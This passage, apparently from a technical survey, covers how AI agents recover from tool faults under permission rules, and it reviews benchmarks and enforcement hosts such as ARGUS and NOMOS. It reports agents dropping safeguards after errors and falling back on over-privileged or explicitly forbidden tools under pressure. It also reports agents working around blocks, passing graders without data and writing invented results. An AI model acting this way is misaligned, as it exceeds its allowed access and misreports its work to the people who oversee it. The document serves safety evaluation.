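In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues compared three setups: no defense, a host that blocked unprotected actions with a generic message, and a host that also told the agent what was missing and how to recover. All three offered the same recovery tools. Four models attempted the twelve tasks with and without faults, for 864 runs in total. In the runs with faults, the first three calls to the protective service failed.

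The agents lost protection in 97 runs without a defense and in none with one. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a host that checks every action correctly should produce zero losses, so this result mostly confirms that the software worked on the tools it covered. The undefended runs are more informative about the models. In those runs, when faults occurred, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks but kept the protection in place in only 19 of them. Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 and kept the protection in only 7 of those.

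The experiment also measured how many tasks agents can still finish once the host enforces the rule. Under faults, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when it also got recovery help. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. In comparisons matched by task, the gains were 31 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 22 for DeepSeek Flash, though the confidence interval for GPT-4o mini reaches zero. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had little to gain because it already finished nearly every task with blocking alone.

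In one database task with no defense in place, the agent ran its query even though the access check was incomplete. With blocking alone, it never finished the task. With help, it used an equivalent access check and a restricted read-only view of the data, and completed the task safely.

The most elaborate part of ARGUS, the test of replacement plans, contributed little here. ARGUS accepted only 23 plans in the experiment, and agents ran 21 of them, so most of the benefit must have come from the check before each action and the specific feedback. A developer could probably start with those two and add plan testing later.

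ARGUS also worked for payments in scripted tests without a language model. The researchers added a payment module without changing the shared code. In one case, a fee rose from 20 to 21 after approval, which invalidated the approval even though the new fee was within the limit. However, the original design let the final action run in all 112 cases where someone's authority had changed or the host could no longer confirm it by the time the action was due. When the host checked current authority at the moment of execution, it refused all 112.

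These guarantees hold only if every route to the action passes through the check, the contract lists the right obligations, and the resource does not change between the last check and the action.

### Falling back on a more powerful tool

A fault in an ordinary tool can also remove safeguards built into that tool. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to change an employee's manager. The normal personnel tools validate the change, notify people and write to an audit log. Another tool writes directly to the employee database and skips the validation and workflow. If the normal tool is briefly down and the agent uses the direct one instead, it can record the right manager, but without the usual safeguards.

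The example comes from ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). Each scenario offers three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The narrow tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The main score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three narrow ones.

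Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did it in fewer than 10%, but it chose powerful tools more often as errors accumulated. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Parkinson and colleagues reran the benchmark on eight models and also ran three small ones without errors, which gives better evidence that faults are the cause. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors and used one too early in 56.6% of those with errors. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B were 6.1% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 12.9%, partly because it often called tools that didn't exist after an error.

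In this benchmark, a second call to the same narrow tool always succeeds, so the agents never needed a powerful tool, even after all three narrow ones had failed once. Parkinson and colleagues tested whether two simple changes would help: labels showing how much power each tool has, and an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry at the same level before moving to a more powerful one. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B as percentages of scenarios. "Early" means before the agent had tried all three narrow tools.

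| What the agent received | Powerful tool, early | Powerful tool, later | Completed with narrow tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38 | 39 | 19 |
| Labels | 19 | 54 | 22 |
| Instruction | 10 | 44 | 40 |
| Both | 3 | 36 | 51 |

The labels halved the early use of powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. In one scenario, the agent without labels switched to a powerful tool after one error. With labels, it tried each narrow tool once and switched to the same powerful tool after three errors. With the labels and the instruction, it retried the first narrow tool and succeeded. A score that counts only early use therefore overstates the labels' effectiveness.

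Even with both changes, this model used a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios, so prompts aren't a substitute for enforcement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 20% of scenarios without extra help. This was mostly because it tried each narrow tool once and then stopped to report the errors, which is safe, but one more try would have completed the task.

General safety training doesn't seem to stop models from using powerful tools too early. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. Both refused more often after the training, but one still used powerful tools too early almost as often as before, and the other did so more often (in 61% of scenarios, up from 50%). Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 65% to 27%.

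### Falling back on a tool the agent knows is unsafe

The ToolPrivBench agents might not have realized that a powerful tool was a bad choice. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) removes this uncertainty by warning the agent explicitly. Its simulated scenarios provide a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same goal, and the prompt tells the agent not to use the harmful one and explains the consequences. The safe tool always returns an error, while the harmful one works.

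The twelve models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. Adding messages that pressured the agent, such as deadlines or threats to its budget, raised the average to 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tool. They still used it in some scenarios, which fits Ma and colleagues' finding that a clear warning often isn't enough. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

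The safe tool failed in every run, so PropensityBench can't separate the effect of the fault from the model's general willingness to use the harmful tool. The effect of pressure is also uncertain. Each pressure message gave the agent up to twelve more turns with a tool that kept failing, so pressure and repeated failure increased together.

In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the benchmark to vary the fault. In one condition, the normal tool worked after one valid retry, and in the other it never worked. They tested seven models in three scenarios. Models used the risky tool more often when the fault was permanent in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and scenario, and less often in none. In the cybersecurity scenario, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the risky tool when a retry would work, but used it in 42 of 102 runs when the fault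 was permanent, each time after the normal tool had failed.

Pressure had no consistent effect in Qi and colleagues' version. With the permanent fault, it increased use of the risky tool in 28 of 168 comparisons, decreased it in 43, and made no difference in the rest. Each comparison had at most six runs per side, so small effects would be easy to miss. Still, these results suggest that some of the increase in PropensityBench came from repeated failure rather than the pressure messages.

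Sometimes no label or warning can identify the unsafe tool, because the danger depends on what the tool is acting on. For example, a forced push, which overwrites the shared copy of some code, may delete a colleague's work if the colleague has changed that copy, but may otherwise be harmless. Lian and colleagues describe a study by Liwen Wang and colleagues, *Recovery Gone Too Far* (2026), in which agents turn to a substitute tool after an ordinary fault such as a rate limit. They report that agents went beyond the limits of the task in 23% to 97% of the risky scenarios. Wang and colleagues propose a monitor that withholds the substitute call once so that the agent can choose again, though an agent that tries again could presumably still make the call.

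### What reliability guidance recommends

AWS's guidance, like much advice on making agents reliable, recommends switching tools when a call fails. It sensibly treats permission denials as failures that an agent shouldn't retry, but its advice on switching doesn't mention the safeguards around the original tool. Elsewhere, AWS recommends falling back on tools "with equivalent capabilities", then on reduced service, and then on a person. The database tool in the personnel example has equivalent capabilities because it can change an employee's manager, but it lacks the same safeguards.

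Some tests also reward agents for switching. Strands Agents' *Recovery Strategy Evaluator*, a documentation page for an agent-building framework, describes a test that scores agents partly on whether their retries used different parameters or tools. It also recommends giving agents several tools that can "partially fulfill the same goal". A developer who used this score alone could prefer an agent that skips the supplier check to one that waits for it.

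*When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from faults, uses a better instruction. Its prompt allows different combinations of tools, but tells the agent to stop and report if no available approach can complete a required step. This helps only if the agent treats the safeguard as a required step. Ma and colleagues' agents often didn't, even though their tasks asked for the safeguard.

### When a substitute is safe

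A safe substitute has to do more than reach the same goal. These conditions combine the lessons of the studies above with the earlier results on payments:

- **The first call failed because of a fault.** If a rule forbade its effect, no other tool should produce that effect.
- **The first call can't still take effect.** Otherwise, switching to a second payment service after a timeout can pay the supplier twice.
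- **Every safeguard still holds.** This includes the ones built into the original tool, such as validation and an audit log.
- **The substitute has no more power than the task needs.** Otherwise, somebody with authority should approve it.
- **The effect is acceptable in the current state.** The host or the agent has to look at the target first, as the forced push shows.

The table applies these conditions to the invoice agent.

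| What failed | Substitute | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier check | Read-only search of the same company records | Yes, if it compares both the name and the account |
| Supplier check | A search for the supplier's website | No, because it doesn't confirm the bank account |
| Payment tool, which rejected the request because of an outage | Another payment tool with the same rules | Yes |
| Payment tool, which timed out | Another payment tool with the same rules | No, until the first payment's outcome is clear |
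| Payment tool, which rejected the request because of an outage | An administrator's tool that can pay from any account | No, unless somebody with authority approves it |

Retrying the protective step is usually better than replacing it, because many outages are short. The supplier check only reads records, so the agent can repeat it without paying anyone twice. Retrying a backup needs more care, because a copy made after the edit has begun might replace the good copy with a damaged one.

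If the supplier check stays unavailable and nothing equivalent exists, the agent should leave the invoice unpaid and report which check is missing. Someone with the authority to waive the check might still decide to pay, for example because a late payment would be costly. The approval prompt should show that the check did not finish, so they know what they are waiving.

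## Testing rules and retries together

An agent can retry sensibly and still fail because a rule is wrong. If a rule lets the invoice agent check a supplier only after it has already checked that supplier, the agent can never do the check, so it can never pay an invoice. It makes sense to test the rules first, and then test how the agent behaves under them when calls fail.

### Rules that no retry can satisfy

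NOMOS, the system that blocked the airline booking retry, uses a compiler to turn a written policy into rules. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules each time. Ordinary code then checks the proposals and keeps those that appear in most of the five readings. Each rule has a condition and a set of tools it guards. The rule blocks those tools while the condition holds or, if the condition is a precondition, until it is met.

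In one case, a shop's policy told agents to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a precondition on every tool, including the only two that could authenticate anyone, which look up a customer by email or by name and zip code. The host would have refused every call in every conversation, and repeating, revising or substituting calls could not have helped.

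The compiler can find this fault without understanding the policy. Let T be the set of tools that a rule guards, and E(c) the set of tools that can make its condition c true. The compiler replaces T with

T′ = T ∖ E(c)

so the rule no longer guards the tools that satisfy it. In the shop's case, the agent could then look up the customer first, and the rule still covered everything else.

The compiler also rejects a rule if no available tool can ever satisfy its condition. If a rule depends on an argument that a tool doesn't take, the compiler removes that tool from the rule. It limits confirmation rules to tools that change something, because otherwise an agent would need the customer's approval to look up a flight.

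Yu and colleagues report that these checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of 53 proposed retail rules. After merging duplicates and dropping proposals with too few votes, the compiler kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate test without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A stronger model also made such mistakes. One of its rules required authentication before the agent could use any of the airline's 14 tools, but the airline had no authentication tool.

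The checks for these deadlocks examine one rule at a time, so they miss deadlocks between rules. Suppose one rule requires the user's approval before the supplier check, and another requires the supplier check before the host may ask for approval. Each rule is fine alone, but together they block every payment. A tester could find this deadlock by listing the steps that have no prerequisites, then repeatedly adding any step whose prerequisites are all on the list. Any step still missing when no more can be added is unreachable.

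### Replaying rules over recorded runs

A rule can also work as written but contradict the policy it came from. In a test with a phone company's policy, one clause told agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time agents should send them, and the rule passed every structural check.

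Yu and colleagues found the faulty rule by applying the rules to recordings of an agent that had worked without them. For each pair of rule and tool, they counted how many calls the rule would have refused in runs that completed their task. The faulty rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%), but none of the 44 calls to reactivate a phone line, which it also covered. The right repair was therefore to remove the payment request tool from the rule and keep the rest.

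Replay needs no new model calls, but it is only a preliminary check. A completed task doesn't prove that every call in it was allowed. Also, when a rule would have refused a call, the recording continues as before, whereas a live agent would change its plan.

The replay flags a combination only if the rule refuses at least 90% of calls, so it can miss a rule that wrongly blocks some calls. It flagged none of the final airline or retail rules, although one airline rule was too broad. The policy forbids changing basic economy flights but allows cabin changes, and the rule blocked both because they use the same tool. All 15 of its refusals in completed runs were for cabin changes, and the researchers confirmed four as wrong. Their hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the rule with those couldn't reveal it.

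### Fewer violations, and less legitimate work

After these checks, Yu and colleagues tested the rules live with Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model. They used the separate hand-written rules to measure violations as a share of the calls that changed something.

| Tasks | Violations without NOMOS | Violations with NOMOS | Tasks completed without | Tasks completed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 39.2% | 47.6% |
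| Retail | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent made a third as many changes with the rules in force, because the host refused 226 attempts. It didn't complete fewer tasks, since most of the refused changes would have been violations. The retail agent made almost as many changes as before, so making fewer changes can't explain its lower rate. Neither agent's difference in task completion is statistically significant, but the airline agent became significantly more likely to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row.

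The retail figures depend on which clauses the reference rules cover. An audit found that the rules had missed refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for itself. Adding a clause for each raised the measured violation rate with NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9%.

The loss was larger on AgentDojo, the security benchmark, where NOMOS lowered the completion of ordinary tasks by 5 percentage points for travel, 8 for banking, 23 for office work and 76 for the chat service Slack. The travel and banking drops could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Most of the loss came from rules that let an agent act only on targets the user had named. In Slack tasks, agents often have to read a message to find out whom to contact.

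The invoice agent would have the same problem. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The host refused this legitimate payment. Retrying can't help, because the agent can't make the user name an account. A test of permission rules therefore needs many ordinary tasks, including ones where the agent has to find the target itself.

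### Testing with the real job's permissions

A test run with the wrong permissions can give a meaningless result, even if the rules and the agent are good. *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing* (Saxton, 2026) describes a two-week comparison of a new search tool with an old one. The new tool responded when Saxton called it directly, and every agent's instructions named it. But when Saxton ran a scheduled job the way it normally runs, the host blocked the call because nobody had added the new tool to any list of permitted tools.

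The agents had instructions to fall back on the old tool, which they were permitted to use. They would have done so on every search and returned plausible results, so after two weeks Saxton would have compared the old tool with itself and found a perfect match. A one-line change to the permissions fixed the problem.

This is one person's home system, but a company could easily make the same mistake. Saxton's direct call never passed through the permission layer. An interactive session, a helper agent and a scheduled job can also have different permissions, so a successful test in one doesn't cover the others. The invoice agent's test should start from the real scheduler, use the real account and confirm which tool produced each result.

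Davidovich and colleagues build a similar check into Boundary-Bench, their test of coding agents under enforced restrictions. Before each run, their software confirms that forbidden operations and a few attempts to get around the restrictions fail, and that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, they discard the run and start a new one, so a faulty setup can't count against the agent.

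### How agents spend their attempts when blocked

The strictest policy in Boundary-Bench raised every agent's costs, and repeated attempts at blocked actions help explain why. Of 2,051 runs with complete logs under this policy, 675 had at least one blocked action. Network blocks made up about 90% of the 5,800 blocked actions, mainly because agents or their software kept trying. Runs that hit a network block had 10.5 of them on average. Runs that hit a block on administrator rights averaged 1.4, and those that hit a file system block had exactly one.

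Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of the blocked network requests went to a destination that the host had already blocked in the same run. One run tried a blocked destination 86 more times. Package installers retry by default, and the log doesn't show whether a retry came from an installer or the model, so these figures don't establish that the models kept retrying. The errors that looked final, such as "read-only file system", led to no further attempts. A blocked website returned a bare "403" code or a refused connection, which can look temporary.

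The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions. With the restrictions, the median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. In nearly all of these runs, the extra cost came from the agent building a workaround, such as compiling tools from source code because it couldn't install them. Measuring only success would not have revealed the extra cost on the first task.

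Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required something the policy forbade. Excluding them reduces the largest fall in success rate from 18.3 percentage points to 13.5. Anyone testing an agent under restrictions should first work out which tasks it can still complete within the rules, and score the others on whether the agent stops and reports the problem.

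### Injecting faults

Waiting for real outages is a slow way to test retries, so testers cause failures deliberately, which is called fault injection. Four faults cover most of the problems in the invoice example:

- **A lost acknowledgement.** The simulated bank makes the payment, and the test then discards its reply.
- **A delayed commit.** The bank accepts the request, the agent receives a timeout, and the payment goes through 90 seconds later.
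- **A denial.** The host refuses a call because of a permission rule.
- **A crash between steps.** The test kills the host at a chosen point, such as after it has sent the payment but before it has recorded the reply.

To simulate a lost acknowledgement, the test has to let the request reach the bank and drop only the reply. If it returns an error instead of making the call, the payment never happens, and even a blind retry looks safe.

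The matrix below gives the correct behavior for an $800 invoice. It includes a definite rejection, where a plain retry is correct, because an agent that never retries a payment would pass most of the other tests.

| Injected failure | During the supplier check | During a payment with a key the bank honors | During a payment without a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service rejects the request and confirms that it did nothing | Repeat the check | Repeat with the original key | Repeat under the same approval |
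| The reply gets lost | Repeat the check before paying | Repeat with the original key | Leave the payment unresolved and tell the user |
| The request takes effect 90 seconds late | Wait or repeat the check, and don't pay yet | Repeat with the original key | Leave it unresolved, even if a lookup finds nothing |
| The host denies the call because policy forbids its effect | Leave the invoice unpaid and report the denial | Stop and report, without splitting the payment or emailing a request | Stop and report, without splitting the payment or emailing a request |
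| The host crashes after sending the request | Repeat the check after the restart | Resume with the stored key and the same approval | Mark the payment as unresolved and ask a person |

The test should compare each run with the simulated bank's ledger, not the agent's report. It should also check how many approvals the run used and whether the user learned about anything unresolved. Every cell needs several runs because a model's actions may vary each time.

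Testing failures in combination can reveal problems that testing them separately doesn't. Suppose an $800 payment goes through but the reply gets lost. The agent retries without an idempotency key, and the host refuses because a second payment would exceed the $1,000 cumulative limit. If the refusal message includes "no money moved", which is true only of the second attempt, the agent may conclude that the supplier is unpaid and email the accounts department. It should report that policy blocked the second payment and that the first may have gone through.

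*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' access to tools, separates three facts that a joint test of rules and retries has to track: whether the rules permitted the action, whether the effect occurred, and whether the caller has acceptable evidence of it. In its lost-reply test, an independent observer recorded the effect while the control software returned "unknown", which was correct because the software had no evidence either way. The paper recommends that the host pass this uncertainty on and keep the original key for any retry on a later turn, but it didn't test whether models then behave better.

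To test crash recovery, Joshi recommends killing the host after the second of three tool results and checking that the first two are still recorded in order. Each call should also have exactly one result. A retried reply can reuse the call identifiers of the reply it replaces, which leaves two results under one identifier, and the host then cannot determine which attempt succeeded.

Passing many small tests doesn't guarantee that the whole host works. In Joshi's own assessment of Crewroom, 22 of 30 design decisions had a passing test for their central requirement, but only 11 met the full checklist. Retry limits didn't meet it, even though a test had confirmed that each episode of failure had a limit.

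### How the error reaches the model

Fault tests also have to deliver errors in the same form as the real host does. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) varied how 13 open models learned about a failed call. In the first study, six of the models received temporary errors, for which the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the six did so in at most 37% of cases when the error stayed in the ordinary tool result, but almost every time when it appeared in a note in the user's message.

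Removing the failed call from the history and adding a note to the user's earlier message helped with temporary errors, but it could do harm when the model couldn't fix the error. After such errors, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool result. It stopped in only 2% when the failed call was removed and a note in the user's earlier message advised it to stop and tell the user. When the failed call stayed and the same note appeared in a new user message, it stopped in every case. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the same problem, but most other models' results changed little between these two forms, so no one form suits every model.

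Woo and colleagues also tried the new-message form with a working coding agent on six tasks, using two sizes of the model Qwen3. In one condition, a data service refused access. With the note, the agent made a single request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs, and in 5 it wrote a results file with invented data. The test was small, but the difference is large, and invented data is worse than a failed task.

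The same method would be dangerous for the payment tool. When an error looks temporary, the model gets a note saying that a retry "is expected to succeed". The software infers the type of error mostly from its wording. On one benchmark, it gave the right advice for 30% of explicit errors, the wrong advice for 4% and none for the rest. Even a correct label doesn't show whether a payment went through. The researchers did not measure side effects and recommend limiting retry advice to calls that only read data or are protected against duplicates.

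A test result applies to one combination of model and host. If a test gives the agent errors in a new message but the real host leaves them in the tool result, the agent may retry, stop or invent data at quite different rates than it did in the test.

### When a good score is misleading

Many benchmarks score an agent by the final state, such as whether the supplier received $800. This can favor unjustified retries. Suppose a payment without a key times out. In a fraction p of test cases, the request was lost. In the rest, the payment has gone through or will do so later. The supplier receives exactly $800 in the first group if the agent always repeats the payment, and in the second group if it never does. If p is above one half, the agent that always repeats the payment scores higher, even though it pays twice in the second group.

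*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) in effect sets p to 1. The benchmark adds tool failures to existing tests, and a call that returns an explicit error, including a timeout, never takes effect, so retrying it can't duplicate anything. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is reasonable for measuring persistence, but a high score doesn't show whether the agent can safely retry a payment.

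A better test grades the decision by what the agent could know, as Liu and colleagues do in RetryBench.

The paper also largely supports Lian and colleagues' criticism that Bench2Robust rewards agents for working around access errors. The score depends on task completion, so an agent gets no credit for cautiously stopping after a 403, a web error code that often means the caller lacks permission.

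But two details make the criticism less serious. First, the random access errors are separate from the permanent blocks that force an agent to switch tools, and the same tool never fails at random more than twice in a row, so an access error in this benchmark behaves like a temporary fault. Second, the five alternative tools that Chen and colleagues added for the retail tasks only look up data, so an agent that switches to one of them isn't getting around a ban on a payment.

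The bigger concern is that training could teach a model to bypass real denials. Chen and colleagues used these scenarios to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Three identical repeated calls halved the reward and four reduced it to zero, but there was no penalty for switching tools after an access error or reward for correctly giving up. With written recovery advice, the untrained model completed 25.9% of tasks that involved access errors, and the trained model completed 36.1%. This is the intended improvement if the errors are faults. Nobody tested whether the trained model also bypasses more real denials, which would be worth checking before using such a model with a payment tool.

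A run can also pass a final-state check after breaking a rule. In Yu and colleagues' retail test without NOMOS, 52 of the 239 runs that passed contained at least one violation. Most of these violations were second changes made on a single confirmation, so the count depends on how strictly one reads the policy. On the strict reading, NOMOS raised the share of retail runs that passed without violations from 41.0% to 47.8%, although the overall pass rate fell slightly.

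Scores can also err in the other direction, by counting blocked attacks as successful. AgentDojo grades one Slack attack by the calls the agent attempted, whether or not those calls ran. NOMOS blocked every malicious call in eleven runs of this attack, but the benchmark counted all eleven as successful. In two office-work runs, the agent kept trying until the conversation exceeded the model's limit. The host had refused all 82 attempts to change something, but the benchmark counted both runs as successful attacks.

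Davidovich and colleagues found both kinds of error in tests of coding agents. In 13 runs, agents passed a task by submitting the expected answer, 79586, without access to the data they were supposed to count. In another task, agents built a working program in the only folder they could write to, but the grader checked a different location. Correcting the grader raised the success rate on that task from zero to 80.6%.

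Using a second language model to grade the runs doesn't remove these problems. Yu and colleagues compared their rule checker with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 159 calls, and their verdicts differed on 77. In 30 of those cases, the model had misjudged facts that could be checked in the transcript, and in 3 the checker had missed a violation. Most of the other disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, for example whether one confirmation could cover several changes.

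### What the log has to record

A tester can catch these errors only if the log records more than the tool calls. This table lists the entries that would reveal the failures in the invoice example.

| What to record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| One identifier for the intended payment, shared by all attempts | That two calls were attempts to pay the same invoice |
| Every request sent, its idempotency key, and the software layer that sent it | Retries below the host's permission check, and keys that changed |
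| The permission decision, the rule behind it and the effect it forbade | A later call that produces a denied effect with another tool |
| Whether the effect occurred, did not occur or is unknown, and the evidence | A retry that succeeded only by luck |
| The approval used, the prompt the user saw and the number of uses | One approval that covered two payments |
| The result of each required safeguard, not just the call to it | A payment made after the supplier check had failed |
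| The exact text that the model received after each failure | A hint that pointed the agent around a denial |
| The reason the run ended and the final report to the user | A run marked "completed" with a payment still unresolved |

The host should write the entry for a payment before it sends the request, as Joshi recommends for any action with side effects. If it waits for the reply, a crash can leave a payment with no record. The entry should start as "unknown" and change only when the host has evidence of the outcome. Joshi also recommends recording exactly one reason why each run ended, because a host that handles an error internally may otherwise store the run as completed.

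The log has to include refused calls as well as executed ones. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the transcript listed the 116 changes the host allowed, but the 226 refused attempts appeared only in a separate log. Someone who read only the transcript would think the agent was cautious, when it had tried to make about three times as many changes as it listed.

Missing log entries are also easy to mistake for good behavior. About 35% of the Boundary-Bench runs exceeded the storage limit for their logs. An incomplete log can show that the host blocked an action but not that it blocked none, so Davidovich and colleagues left those runs out of their counts. A company looking for duplicate payments should also leave runs with incomplete logs out of its counts, and check those runs against the bank's records.
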